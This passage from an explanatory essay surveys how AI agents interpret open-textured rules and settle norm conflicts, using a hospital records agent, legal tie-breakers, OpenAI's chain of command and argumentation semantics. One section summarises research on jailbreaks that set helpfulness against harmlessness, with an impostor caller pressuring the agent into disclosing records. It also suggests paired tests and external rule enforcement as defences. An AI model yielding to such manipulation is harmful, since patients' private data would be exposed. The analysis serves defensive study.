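Even a perfect translation of N2 would contain the word "emergency". Philosophers of law call such terms open-textured, meaning that however carefully you define them, there can be cases where the definition gives no right answer. Licato (2021), in *How Should AI Interpret Rules?*, illustrates this with a guard robot whose owners give it one rule, "No vehicles in the park." The robot confiscates a child's toy car. The owners limit the rule to motorised vehicles, and the robot then counts a motorised wheelchair as a violation. They add an exception for mobility, and the robot blocks an ambulance. Each repair adds words that need interpreting, and the owners end up relying on "reasonable exceptions".

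A hospital could go through the same cycle. It might define an emergency as an immediate threat to life, then get a call from a doctor about an unconscious patient who is stable but due for an injection within the hour. Adding "or a risk of serious harm" would cover that call but raise the question of what counts as serious. Licato does not regard this as a defect, because rule-makers often use loose words on purpose so that the people applying a rule can deal with situations nobody predicted.

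A statistical classifier could draw the line instead. In Licato's story, the robot scores a group of nearly identical mopeds, bans those at 50.01% and ignores those at 49.99%. Its owners can explain this by pointing to the scores, but they cannot justify it to the riders. Licato argues that an AI system should instead support its interpretation with the kinds of arguments lawyers use when they dispute the meaning of a text. These appeal to the ordinary meaning of a word, past decisions, the purpose of the rule or the intentions of its drafters. The system should adopt the interpretation whose supporting arguments are hardest to defeat, and be ready to answer objections.

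For the doctor's call about the injection, the ordinary meaning of "emergency" might count against applying the term, because the patient is stable. The purpose of N2 counts in favour, since the hospital adopted it to stop clinicians from treating people blindly. A past decision to release a list before a similar injection would also count in favour, unless the patient could show a relevant difference. The agent therefore treats "emergency" more as a conclusion it has to defend than as a fact it looks up, and the patient can attack that conclusion just as they can attack the priority of N2 over N1.

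Licato makes two points against the view that a sufficiently accurate black box would make these arguments unnecessary. The first is that such a system would either consider the arguments internally, in which case it might as well present them, or risk missing one that matters. But a neural network can weigh considerations without being able to report them accurately, so it might not be able to present the arguments it considered. The second, stronger point is that people can check whether two cases were treated alike only if they know the reasons for each decision. Knowing the reasons also lets people see which interpretations depended on one that later turns out to be false.

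Licato admits that some disputes about meaning come down to values, and that the arguments may then not clearly favour any interpretation. A court can take months over such a case, but the records agent has to give the doctor some answer before the injection.

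## Finding conflicts between norms and settling them

If the doctor's call is an emergency, N2 applies as well as N1, and the agent cannot obey both. This is a norm conflict, a situation in which no available action complies with every applicable norm. The hospital can settle a conflict in advance by writing down which norm prevails, as it did with the line N2 > N1 in its defeasible rules. But someone has to notice the conflict first, and the patient can reasonably ask why the hospital ranks the norms that way.

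### Kinds of conflict

The simplest conflict is between a norm that requires an action and one that forbids it, like N2 and N1 on the night of the call. Two obligations can also conflict if the agent cannot fulfil both. Joyce (2020), in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, gives the example of a shop worker who must answer the phone at once and also attend to customers at the till. The two duties conflict only when the phone rings while the worker is serving someone. Likewise, an agent could follow both N1 and N2 for months before an emergency call came in about a patient who had not consented.

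A clash between a permission and a prohibition is milder, because nobody has to use a permission. Suppose one hospital policy permits the agent to tell relatives how a patient is doing, while N1 forbids this without consent. The agent can avoid breaking any norm by saying nothing. *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, a survey by Santos, Zahn and colleagues, reports that some researchers call this an inconsistency and keep the word "conflict" for cases where a violation is unavoidable. Most of the systems in the survey check for both. The hospital should too, because a relative who hears nothing may complain that the policy led them to expect news.

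### Comparing the scopes of two norms

Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, treat a conflict as an overlap. Each norm has a scope: the agents and roles it covers, the details of the action it concerns, and the period when it is in force. A prohibition conflicts with an obligation or a permission when three conditions hold:

1. The agents, roles and actions in the two norms can match.
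2. At least one set of values satisfies the limits in both norms.
3. The periods overlap.

In their example, one norm obliges an agent to place a sensor at grid positions where X is between 10 and 50 and Y is between 5 and 45. Another norm forbids placing it where X is between 5 and 60 and Y is between 15 and 40. If you draw each norm's scope as a rectangle, the norms conflict where the rectangles overlap, which is where X is between 10 and 50 and Y is between 15 and 40.

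Vasconcelos and colleagues settle the conflict by narrowing one of the norms, which they call curtailing it. If the obligation is to stay unchanged, they remove the overlap from the prohibition, which then covers only values of X from 5 up to 10 and from just above 50 to 60. Some other systems would void the whole prohibition, including the parts that cause no conflict.

The general procedure is to make one copy of the losing norm for each limit in the winning norm, and to add the opposite of that limit to the copy. Suppose N2 wins. N1 then becomes three prohibitions on disclosing records without consent:

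- to anyone who is not a treating clinician
- when there is no emergency
- when the clinician does not need the information

Together they forbid every disclosure without consent except one that meets all of N2's conditions. This would help a patient who wanted to know how much of N1 was left. (The published method does not cover conditional norms, so the hospital would have to treat consent and the emergency as details of the act of disclosing. Vasconcelos and colleagues sketch an extension for conditions.)

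If a new norm conflicts with n existing norms that each have c limits, and the new norm is the one modified each time, it can split into cⁿ copies. Ten existing norms with four limits each would produce over a million. Vasconcelos and colleagues consider this worst case unlikely in practice, since a new norm will rarely conflict with all the others.

Their method also keeps a history of the norms so that it can undo a curtailment. To remove a norm, the system goes back to the point before the norm was adopted and adds the later norms again. If a successful challenge removed N2, N1 would regain the scope it had lost, and nobody would have to remember which exceptions N2 had caused.

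Someone must still decide which norm to curtail. An earlier version by the same researchers always curtailed the prohibition, to leave agents as many choices as possible. In a hospital, this would mean curtailing the prohibitions that protect privacy in every conflict. The later version uses explicit policies to choose, and curtails the newly added norm if no policy covers the pair.

### Conflicts that the wording does not show

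Two norms can also conflict when they name different actions. In the main scenario of Vasconcelos and colleagues' paper, a military commander must evacuate stranded aid workers, but helicopters must not fly in bad weather. The system can find this conflict only because someone has specified that evacuating people involves gathering intelligence, flying a helicopter to the area and lifting them out. The commander could instead ask a partner force to send its own helicopters, but that would require sharing intelligence, which another norm forbids. The system works out which exception each plan would need and leaves the choice to people. This is sensible, because an exception to the flying ban would make the norms consistent without making it any safer to fly in bad weather.

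A records agent would need similar background knowledge. For example, a patient prescribed insulin probably has diabetes, so permission to share prescriptions can conflict with a ban on sharing diagnoses. Someone has to give the agent that link, and Vasconcelos and colleagues concede that collecting such knowledge is not trivial in realistic settings.

There is also a gap in the detection methods themselves. Santos and colleagues found that every method in their survey compares norms two at a time. Suppose the hospital has these three rules:

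- Give treating clinicians what they need in an emergency.
- Disclose nothing by phone until a call-back has confirmed the caller.
- Make no outgoing calls at night.

Any two of these rules are compatible, so checking them in pairs would find no conflict. The agent could disclose after a call-back, disclose without one, or disclose nothing, depending on which rule you leave out. But with all three in force, it cannot help the doctor without breaking one.

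Some methods run before the system is deployed, and others run while the agent is working. Checking in advance gives the hospital time to think, and the resulting decision has an author and a date, which helps anyone who later wants to challenge it. But advance checks can only cover combinations of circumstances that the designers have described. The hospital would probably need both kinds of method, with the agent recording any conflict it discovers during a call and how it settled the conflict.

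### Higher source, later date, narrower scope

Legal theory has three classic principles for deciding which of two conflicting norms prevails: the one from the higher source (*lex superior*), the more recent one (*lex posterior*) or the more specific one (*lex specialis*). Most of the systems Santos and colleagues describe settle conflicts by ranking norms, and several base their ranking on these principles.

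The principles make decisions easier to contest because they refer to public facts about the norms. Some other systems refer to the agent's own goals instead. In ANA, a system the survey describes, the agent adds its motivation to obey the first norm to its motivation to break the second, compares this with the total for obeying the second and breaking the first, and follows the option with the higher total. The motivations include the rewards and punishments attached to each norm. Such an agent could explain to the patient that releasing the list suited its goals better, but that gives the patient no reason to accept the decision.

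Now suppose that N1 comes from a statute, and that N2 comes from a protocol the hospital adopted later, specifically for emergencies. The tie-breakers disagree:

| Tie-breaker | Norm that prevails | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Higher source | N1, the statute | Withhold the list |
| Later date | N2, the newer norm | Release the list |
| Narrower scope | N2, which covers only emergencies | Release the list |

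The tie-breakers need their own order of priority. If any two could outweigh the third, a hospital could override any statute by writing a newer and narrower protocol. One of the systems in the survey, which settles conflicts between an activity and its parts, requires a complete ordering of its criteria for this reason.

Another system, OWL-POLAR, restricts when the date and scope tie-breakers apply. It uses the later date only when the same authority issued both norms, because comparing dates across authorities can mislead. It uses the narrower scope only when both norms belong to the same organisation and one can count as an exception to the other. A legislature wrote N1 and a hospital wrote N2, so neither tie-breaker applies. The conflict is then settled by rank alone, and the agent should withhold the list.

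That result is hard on an unconscious patient, but I think the restriction is right. If the law ought to allow disclosure in emergencies, the statute should contain the exception or authorise hospitals to write one. Either way, N2 would have the statute's authority, and its narrower scope could then count in its favour. The patient's best argument may be about whether the hospital had the power to adopt N2. None of the three tie-breakers settles that, so the hospital should record the source of N2's authority as well as when it adopted the protocol.

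### What counts as narrower

The table also relied on N2 being narrower than N1, which is true if you compare the actions they cover but not if you compare the conditions under which they apply. N1 applies when the patient has not consented. N2 applies when a treating clinician needs the allergy list in an emergency, whether or not the patient has consented. These conditions overlap, but neither contains the other. N2's action is narrower because giving a clinician an allergy list is one way of disclosing a record.

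*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) compares the actions if both norms apply in the situation. Its example is close to the hospital case. Karli tells an AI agent not to share her medical records. After marrying, she says it may tell her husband what prescriptions she takes, and after having children, she says it must share her health conditions with them. Each later statement is narrower than the original ban, so the agent treats it as an exception.

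The order of the statements matters in some cases and not in others. Under the cautious version of their rules, which treats sharing as forbidden unless Karli has allowed it:

- A later permission creates an exception to a broader ban.
- A later ban that is at least as broad as a permission cancels it.
- A narrower ban creates an exception to a broader permission, whichever came first.

Olson and colleagues prove that their rules never make the same act both permissible and impermissible in the same situation. But consistency doesn't guarantee that the agent has understood Karli. Suppose she first says that it must share her health conditions with her children, and later says, "Do not share my medical records." Under Olson and colleagues' rules, the agent would stop telling the children about her health. Santos and colleagues describe an older system, the NoA architecture, that would let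 the narrower norm prevail regardless of which came first, so the agent would still tell them. Karli might have meant either. The agent should ask her if it has time, and otherwise should at least record which interpretation it chose.

Their rules would also need changes before a hospital could use them for N2. They are used only to check plans the agent is already considering, so "you must share" has the same effect as "you may share". The agent would be allowed to give the doctor the list but would have no duty to. And because the rules deal with one person's wishes, they provide no way to rank a statute above a protocol.

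### Colouring a graph of conflicts

If the hospital has more than a few norms, it may want to settle many conflicts at once. Joyce's dissertation (online 2025) does this by combining formal argumentation with graph colouring. It treats each norm as an argument and draws it as a point. It joins conflicting norms with a line and treats them as attacking each other.

The basic algorithm has three steps:

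1. Colour the points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The norms of any one colour are then free of conflicts with each other.
2. Give each colour a score. If the hospital has ranked its norms, the score can be the number of conflicts in which a norm of that colour outranks its opponent.
3. Follow the norms of the highest-scoring colour and drop the rest.

A second version also adds any leftover norm that doesn't conflict with any norm in the chosen set. A third keeps all the norms. It works through the colours from best to worst and curtails each norm that conflicts with one it has already accepted. The curtailed norm means "follow this unless the other norm applies and you can follow that one". A fourth combines the two improvements. Apart from the colouring, it takes time proportional to at most the cube of the number of norms. The colouring can be fast if it doesn't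 have to use as few colours as possible.

Joyce proves that the basic algorithm always produces an admissible set, a set of arguments that do not attack each other and that counter every attack from outside. Because all attacks here are mutual, every norm counters its own attackers, so any set without internal conflicts is admissible. The proof therefore guarantees only that the chosen norms do not conflict with each other. It does not show that the algorithm respects the hospital's ranking, and the algorithm may not do so.

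Suppose the hospital adds N4, which forbids the agent to contact patients in intensive care. If the patient is in intensive care, N4 conflicts with N3, the duty to notify. The hospital ranks N2 above N1 and N3 above N4, so the agent should release the list and send the notice. The conflict between N1 and N2 is separate from the one between N3 and N4, and two colours are enough to keep conflicting norms apart. A colouring algorithm that takes the norms in order could easily give N1 and N3 one colour, and N2 and N4 the other. Each colour then contains the higher-ranked norm from one conflict and the lower-ranked norm from the other, so their scores are equal. Whichever colour the algorithm picks, the agent will violate the hospital's ranking, either by withholding the list or by failing to notify the patient.

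The second version does not help, because each leftover norm conflicts with a norm in the chosen set. Curtailment does not help either, because it still gives priority to the colour that came first. If the patient asked why no notice arrived, the true answer would be that N4 happened to have the same colour as N2. The hospital could avoid this by settling unconnected conflicts separately, but a similar problem could still arise within a larger connected group of norms.

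The tie-breaker formulas also need care. Joyce defines *lex posterior* in words as favouring the more recent norm, but the printed formula gives points to the earlier one. Read literally, the formula for narrower scope is backwards too, because it would rank "don't eat with your fingers", which has no conditions, above an exception for people who are eating asparagus. If a hospital copied these formulas, its program would run but give priority to the wrong norms.

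These slips do not affect Joyce's tests, which used 16 artificial norms with arbitrary ranks and randomly generated conflicts. The tests mainly counted how many norms survived. The basic algorithm kept more norms than a method that dropped them at random, but fewer than an earlier argumentation method that looks for a largest admissible set. Joyce acknowledges that this count ignores how important the norms are, so a further test scored the sets by rank. Adding the leftover norms did not change that score. Joyce did not test the versions with curtailment, although they are the most relevant to a hospital that wants to keep N1 for every other call.

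### Weighing violations when the facts are uncertain

So far the agent has known which norms apply. But the doctor on the phone may be an impostor, and a ranking of norms cannot represent how likely that is. Alcaraz notes that methods based on explicit norms often work poorly when an action's consequences are unclear and every option breaks a rule.

In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) address uncertainty about consequences. They model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. They write the norms in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. N3, for example, might be written as a requirement that a notice eventually follow every disclosure without consent. The agent then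 looks for a way of acting that satisfies the norms as far as possible, even when it cannot satisfy them all.

The idea is easiest to see in a single choice. Let w₁ and w₂ be the costs of violating N1 and N2, and let p be the probability that the caller is a clinician who needs the list. Releasing the list violates N1 for certain, at a cost of w₁. Withholding it violates N2 only if the caller is genuine, so the expected cost is p × w₂. The agent should release the list if

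p × w₂ > w₁.

If the hospital considers a violation of N2 five times as bad as a violation of N1, the agent should release the list whenever p is above 20%. The patient might be alarmed that the agent would give the list to a caller who was probably lying. It would do so because the calculation treats a disclosure to an impostor as no worse than a disclosure to a doctor. If the hospital adds a further penalty of 5 for disclosing to an impostor, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 5, the condition becomes 5p > 1 + 5(1 − p), and the threshold rises to 60%.

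This calculation is simpler than the planning problem that Kasenberg and Scheutz address, and it involves a different kind of uncertainty. A Markov decision process assumes that the agent knows its current state and is unsure only about the results of its actions, but the hospital's agent is unsure who is calling. To plan a call-back as a way of finding out, it would need a model that also represents uncertainty about the current state.

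Weights give an objector something precise to challenge, but it is hard to justify a weight of 5 rather than 3. They also let many small violations outweigh a serious one, which a strict ranking does not. In related work, *Severity-sensitive norm-governed multi-agent planning*, Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum (2017) aim to help teams of agents avoid the more critical violations and limit the effects of those that still occur. A hospital may find it easier to agree on which violations are critical than on exact weights.

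The numbers could come from observation instead. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz present an algorithm that infers from an agent's behaviour how much weight it gives to each norm. A hospital could apply this to its night staff, but if they usually release records to anyone who sounds like a doctor, the algorithm will give N1 a low weight. The result would describe what the staff do, and a patient could fairly object that it does not justify doing the same.

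The evidence for the planning method is also limited. Kasenberg and Scheutz tested it as a proof of concept in a simulated vacuum-cleaning task, which has much lower stakes and far fewer possible situations than a hospital.

### OpenAI's chain of command

Developers of language models also have to settle conflicts, and one published solution is much like the legal tie-breakers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, acknowledges that its general goals are too broad to settle what a model should do when they conflict. It therefore gives instructions different levels of authority, called a chain of command. A model should obey developers and users except where an instruction falls into a category that requires it to refuse or give a safer answer.

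OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has a level, and that when two conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. For example, no user or developer can override the hard safety boundary against helping a user make a bomb. But a user who asks the model to "roast" them (insult them for fun) can generally override OpenAI's policy against abuse. OpenAI wrote both rules and deliberately gave the abuse policy a lower level, so it is in effect a defeasible rule.

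*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, summarises the full order of precedence as platform rules, developers' instructions, users' instructions, then guidelines. Within a level, explicit instructions override implicit ones, and if that does not settle the conflict, later instructions override earlier ones. A higher source therefore takes priority over a later date, as it would under the restricted legal tie-breakers. The summary does not list narrower scope as a separate test, though an explicit instruction will often be narrower than an implicit one.

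Suppose the hospital built its records agent on a model that follows this order. The hospital would be the developer and the doctor on the phone would be the user, so the doctor could not override N1 just by insisting. But if the hospital typed both N1 and N2 into the agent's instructions, both would have a developer's authority, even though N1 restates a statute. Both are also explicit, so unless one of OpenAI's higher rules covered the case, the remaining tie-breaker would be which norm came later in the instructions. Someone who rearranged the paragraphs could unknowingly change whether patients' records stay private. The hospital should state which norm prevails and why.

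This arrangement poses a further difficulty for the patient, who gives the model no instructions and so has no level in the chain of command. The patient's interests count only through rules that OpenAI or the hospital has written. That may be enough to produce good decisions, but a chain of command mainly determines whose instructions the agent follows, and the patient, who gave none, is complaining about how the agent treated them.

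The commentary's biggest general criticism is that the examples in the *Model Spec* are often too easy, because several considerations favour the same answer. Harder examples would show at what point the right answer changes. A call from a plausible doctor whom nobody can verify, about a patient who may be in danger, would be a better test than a request for help with a bomb. Hard examples would also help people contest decisions, because they could compare the decision in one hard case with the decision in another.

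### Whether language models can reason through a conflict

People can see from a published order of priority among norms what a model should do. A rule engine executes such an order line by line, but a language model has to be trained to follow it. Millière (2025) argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that current training methods do not achieve this when someone is trying to exploit a conflict between norms.

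Developers commonly train models to follow three norms, which are to be helpful, honest and harmless. Training on human preferences makes models much more likely to follow these norms in ordinary use. But the norms can conflict, and Millière argues that most attacks that get models to misbehave work by setting one against another. For instance, an attacker may present a harmful request so that refusing it seems unhelpful. Fraudsters manipulate people in the same way, but according to Millière, people generally resist it better because they can stop and consider which norm matters more in the circumstances. He argues that models lack a robust ability to do this, and have only learned to respond safely to particular kinds of prompt. He calls this shallow alignment, and says that training models to reason at length before answering has not fixed it and may even have introduced new weaknesses.

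The records agent would be exposed to this sort of pressure. An impostor could describe the patient's danger so vividly that checking the caller's identity began to seem cruel. The facts relevant to N2 would be the same as in a calmer call, but the agent might treat them differently. A night clerk might do so too, as Millière claims only that people are generally more resilient.

He argues that attackers can exploit conflicts between norms because models cannot deliberate about those conflicts. A successful attack supports the claim that the conflicts can be exploited, but it does not establish the cause, because a model might be able to reason well about a conflict and still fail to do so under pressure. If models lack the ability, better reasoning should help, but if they have it and do not use it reliably, developers need to train them to use it when an attacker is trying to prevent it.

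The claim about ability is also the most likely to become outdated as models improve. Millière wrote about the models of 2025, and reasoning has improved a good deal since then. But a high score on a reasoning benchmark would not refute him, because his claim is about whether a model can detect and resolve a conflict when the prompt is designed to prevent it. A newly discovered attack on a 2026 model would not be enough to confirm the claim either, because the attack might exploit something other than a conflict between norms.

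A more informative test would use pairs of cases. Some pairs would differ only in things that should not matter, such as how upset the caller sounds or whether they flatter the agent. Others would differ in one fact that should matter, such as whether the ward confirms the caller's name. A model that resolves the conflict for good reasons should answer both cases the same way in the first kind of pair and differently in the second. The hospital could run this test on the model it planned to use and repeat it whenever the model changed. It would need many pairs, including some written by people trying to mislead the model, because a model could learn the right response to familiar cases and still fail on new ones.

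The hospital could also take the ranking out of the model's control. In an arrangement like GRACE, the language model reads the call and proposes an action, while separate software applies the written priorities. A caller could then not change the ranking by persuading the model that N2 outranks N1, but could still trigger N2 by persuading it that there is an emergency, if the model supplies that fact to the software. The conditions of N2 therefore need checks that do not depend on how convincing the caller is, such as calling the ward back or looking at the patient's admission record.

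## Working out which arguments survive attack

Ranking N2 above N1 does not end the dispute over the doctor's call. The patient can still argue that N2 never applied, because nobody checked who was calling, and the hospital can reply that somebody did. Formal argumentation has rules, which the field calls semantics, for computing which arguments stand once all the replies are in. Four arguments are enough to show how they work:

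- A: withhold the list, because the patient has not consented.
- B: release the list, because a treating clinician needs it in an emergency.
- C: nobody checked the caller's identity, so a name and a ward do not show that the caller is a clinician.
- D: the ward's switchboard confirmed the caller, so somebody did check.

### Three ways to attack an argument

The hospital first has to work out which arguments attack which. ASPIC+, Modgil and Prakken's framework, derives attacks from the arguments' contents. An ASPIC+ argument starts from premises and applies strict or defeasible rules to reach a conclusion, and it can contain smaller arguments. B, for instance, contains the argument that the caller gave a clinician's name and ward and is therefore a treating clinician. This smaller argument uses the hospital's rule C1.

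An opponent can attack an argument in three ways:

- Undermining denies a premise. The patient could deny that there was an emergency, and D undermines C by denying that nobody checked.
- Rebutting denies a conclusion that rests on a defeasible rule. A and B rebut each other, because one concludes that the agent should withhold the list and the other that it should release it.
- Undercutting denies that the premises support the conclusion in this case. C grants that the caller gave a name and a ward, and does not claim that the caller was an impostor. It denies only that the one shows the other.

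An opponent cannot rebut a conclusion that follows by a strict rule, so they have to attack the premises or an earlier step.

A and B rebut each other, and ASPIC+ uses preferences to decide which of these attacks succeed. If narrower norms take priority, B's attack on A succeeds and A's attack on B fails. If norms from higher sources take priority and N1 comes from a statute, only A's attack succeeds. Value-based argumentation instead ranks the values behind the arguments. An undercut succeeds regardless of how its target is ranked. This makes sense for C, because the importance of N2 is not evidence about who was on the phone.

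C and D contradict each other, because D concludes that somebody checked and C assumes that nobody did. D attacks C but C does not attack D if the hospital treats "nobody checked" as an assumption that any record of a check overrides, or if it trusts the switchboard's record more. The calculations below assume that one of these conditions holds.

### Critical questions

Somebody also has to think of C. Argumentation schemes, which the philosopher Douglas Walton and others have catalogued, make this depend less on luck. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes a scheme as a template for debate, with premises, a conclusion, and critical questions that point to ways of attacking the argument.

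In the scheme for expert opinion, a person is an expert in some field and asserts something within that field, so the assertion is plausibly true. The agent relies on this scheme when it takes the doctor's word that the patient needs a drug tonight. The usual critical questions produce all three kinds of attack:

| Critical question | Possible objection | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Is the caller an expert? | No doctor of that name works at the hospital | Undermining |
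| Does the claim lie within the caller's field? | The caller is a dermatologist judging the risk of an anaesthetic | Undermining |
| What did the caller actually assert? | The transcript has "may need", not "needs" | Undermining |
| Is the caller reliable? | The caller has a personal dispute with the patient | Undercutting |
| Do other experts agree? | The consultant on duty judged that the drug could wait | Rebutting |
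| Does evidence support the claim? | The caller had not examined the patient | Undercutting |

The hospital must decide whether raising a question is enough to attack an argument, or whether the objector also needs some evidence. Only the hospital has the call log, and the patient was unconscious, so it would be unfair to make the patient prove that nobody checked. C should therefore stand until the hospital produces a record of a check. But if the patient alleges a personal dispute, the patient should give some reason for believing that it exists, because otherwise suspicion alone could defeat any doctor's word. These decisions about the burden of proof determine which attacks enter the graph, and they can settle a case before anyone applies a semantics.

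### Dung's framework

Dung's framework is a pair (𝒜, R), where 𝒜 is a set of arguments and R contains the pair (x, y) whenever x attacks y. If the narrower norm takes precedence, the hospital's graph is a chain in which D attacks C, C attacks B, and B attacks A.

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible. For example, {A, D} is conflict-free but not admissible, because B attacks A and neither A nor D attacks B. {B, D} is admissible, because D attacks C, which is B's only attacker. Someone could hold an admissible set of arguments in a debate without contradicting themselves, and could answer every objection raised so far.

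The grounded extension is the most cautious way of choosing such a position. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) gives the standard procedure for computing it, where Γ(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. The procedure starts from the empty set E₀ and computes Eₖ₊₁ = Γ(Eₖ) until the set stops changing. The empty set defends exactly those arguments that nothing attacks, so the first step adds them.

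Suppose the hospital has not yet found the switchboard's record, so D is missing:

1. Nothing attacks C, so C goes in.
2. C attacks B, which is A's only attacker, so A goes in.
3. Nothing more qualifies. The grounded extension is {C, A}, and the agent should have withheld the list.

Once the hospital adds D, the procedure starts with D instead. D attacks C, so B goes in too. The grounded extension is {D, B}, and the release was right.

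The steps also serve as an explanation, and they show the patient where a new argument would change the outcome. The patient might reply with argument E, that the switchboard confirmed that a doctor of that name works on the ward, but not that the caller was that doctor. E undercuts D and nothing attacks E, so the grounded extension becomes {E, C, A}. The patient could also dispute the ranking of the norms. If N1 takes priority because it comes from the higher source, A attacks B and nothing attacks A. The grounded extension then contains A with or without D, so the caller's identity no longer matters.

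Whether an argument is accepted depends on which other arguments are in the graph, so the reviewer has to decide which graph to use. Suppose the agent released the list without checking, and the hospital found the switchboard's record the next morning. The reviewer's graph contains D, but the agent's graph at the time of the call did not. The reviewer would find that the caller was a doctor, but that the agent had no adequate reason to believe this when it released the list. The patient deserves to be told both findings, and the second should change how the agent handles the next call.

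### When arguments attack in circles

In a finite graph without cycles, such as the chain above, the main semantics agree. They can differ when arguments attack each other. Suppose there are only two arguments, A and B, and the hospital has no way of ranking N1 and N2, so A and B attack each other. Each argument now has an attacker, so the procedure for the grounded extension stops at once with the empty set.

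An admissible set is a preferred extension if no larger admissible set contains it. Here there are two preferred extensions, {A} and {B}, which show that both positions are defensible. The grounded extension shows only that neither has won. An argument is credulously accepted if at least one extension contains it, and sceptically accepted if all of them do. A and B are each credulously but not sceptically accepted, so neither semantics determines what the agent should do. The hospital needs a written default for ties, such as passing the decision to a person. The record should then show that the default decided the matter, because the patient may want to challenge it.

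A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. It leaves no argument undecided, which is useful if the agent has to act, but some graphs have no stable extension. One argument that attacks only itself, such as a message stating that nothing in it is true, is enough to cause this if no other argument attacks it. The message cannot belong to a conflict-free set, and no such set attacks it. Anyone able to add a message like this to the hospital's graph could therefore remove every verdict, including those unrelated to the message.

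The grounded and preferred extensions can also give different answers about which arguments to accept. Suppose B attacks A again, and two records count against the caller, who gave a doctor's name. The staff roster lists that doctor as on leave abroad, while the theatre log lists the same doctor as operating. Either record would defeat B, but they contradict each other. The grounded extension is empty, because every argument has an attacker. There are two preferred extensions, one containing the roster and A, the other containing the log and A. A is in both, so it is sceptically accepted even though nobody knows which record is right.

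Researchers call this pattern floating reinstatement. It seems right to withhold the list here, since according to either record the caller was not that doctor. But there is also a case for leaving the question undecided, as the grounded extension does, because two contradictory records give some reason to distrust both. Horty, whose theory of reasons GRACE uses, wrote a paper on cases where floating conclusions look wrong.

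Circles of odd length cause a further problem. If two clerks each call the other unreliable, there are two preferred extensions, each containing one clerk's report. If three clerks form a circle in which each accuses the next, no report can defend itself, and the only preferred extension within the circle is empty. It is hard to see why a third clerk should matter so much. A semantics called CF2 treats the two cases alike. It divides the graph into groups whose members can all reach one another by following attacks, and deals with the groups in order. Within each group it takes any conflict-free set that can't be enlarged without creating a conflict, then removes whatever that set attacks in later groups. Three clerks then give three options, each trusting one clerk. If all three reports count against B, every option rejects B and accepts A.

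Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin's *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics* reviews Dung's four original semantics and seven later ones. The grounded extension is probably the best starting point for the hospital because it is always unique, a person can check it by hand, and it contains no argument that depends on an unsettled conflict. The preferred extensions are more useful to a reviewer who wants to see which positions remain open.

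### Grading arguments instead of accepting them

In Dung's framework, a weak objection that nobody has answered counts as much as a strong one. Gradual semantics instead give each argument a strength between 0 and 1, and usually allow arguments to support as well as attack one another. Each argument starts with a base score, which is its strength before any attacks or support. People can set these scores, or a language model can propose them.

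DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate, is a widely used example. Dejl and colleagues define it in two steps. First, combine the strengths v₁, …, vₙ of an argument's attackers into

vₐ = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ),

and combine the supporters into vₛ in the same way. If there are none, the value is 0. Then adjust the base score v₀:

- If the attackers are stronger, the strength is v₀ − v₀ × (vₐ − vₛ).
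- If the supporters are stronger, it is v₀ + (1 − v₀) × (vₛ − vₐ).
- If they are equal, it stays at v₀.

So the balance between the two sides moves the score some fraction of the way towards 0 or 1.

Let the claim be "release was right", with a base score of 0.5. B supports the claim and A attacks it, while C still attacks B and D still attacks C. The base scores are 0.6 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.7 for C and 0.9 for D. With only A and B, the supporter leads by 0.2, so the claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60. Adding C cuts B to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.24, and the claim falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.32. Adding D cuts C to 0.07, which restores most of B:

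| Arguments in the graph | Strength of C | Strength of B | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | not present | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| A, B, C | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.07 | 0.744 | 0.572 |

If the hospital counts a claim as established at 0.5 or above, the verdict changes in the same places as the grounded extension did when B attacked A. But the claim's score does not fully return to 0.60, because D's base score is slightly below 1 and so C keeps a little strength. If D's base score were 1, the claim's score would return to 0.60.

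Grading helps when the patient adds E, the objection that the switchboard confirmed only the doctor's name. In Dung's framework, adding E was enough to overturn the release. With DF-QuAD, the result depends on how good the objection is. If E has a base score of 0.2, the claim falls only to about 0.52 and the release stands. If E has a base score of 0.5, the claim falls to about 0.45 and the patient wins. The release stands as long as the strength of D remains above roughly 0.64, so the two sides know how much doubt about the switchboard would overturn it.

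The drawback is that the parties now have to argue about numbers. Before, the patient could read and dispute the ranking of N2 above N1 as a single line. Now that ranking is expressed as the gap between 0.8 and 0.6, and those scores are as hard to justify as the weights on violations were.

The choice of formula also affects the claim's strength. Han and colleagues compare DF-QuAD with quadratic energy semantics, which adds up the strengths of the supporters and subtracts those of the attackers. If the result is z, the base score moves z²/(1 + z²) of the way towards 1 when z is positive, or towards 0 when z is negative. For the three graphs in the table, the claim's strength is then about 0.519, 0.498 and 0.505. The verdicts are the same as before, but the margins are much smaller.

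Suppose the patient also objects to the release because the agent never tried to reach a relative, and this objection has a base score of 0.3. DF-QuAD combines it with A to make 0.72, slightly less than B's 0.744, and the claim ends at 0.512. Quadratic energy adds the two objections to make 0.9, which is more than B's strength, and the claim ends at about 0.480. With the same arguments and base scores, the release is therefore justified under DF-QuAD but not under quadratic energy. The hospital should choose and publish its formula before any dispute begins, and a reviewer should be wary of any verdict that another reasonable formula would reverse.

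### What the computation costs

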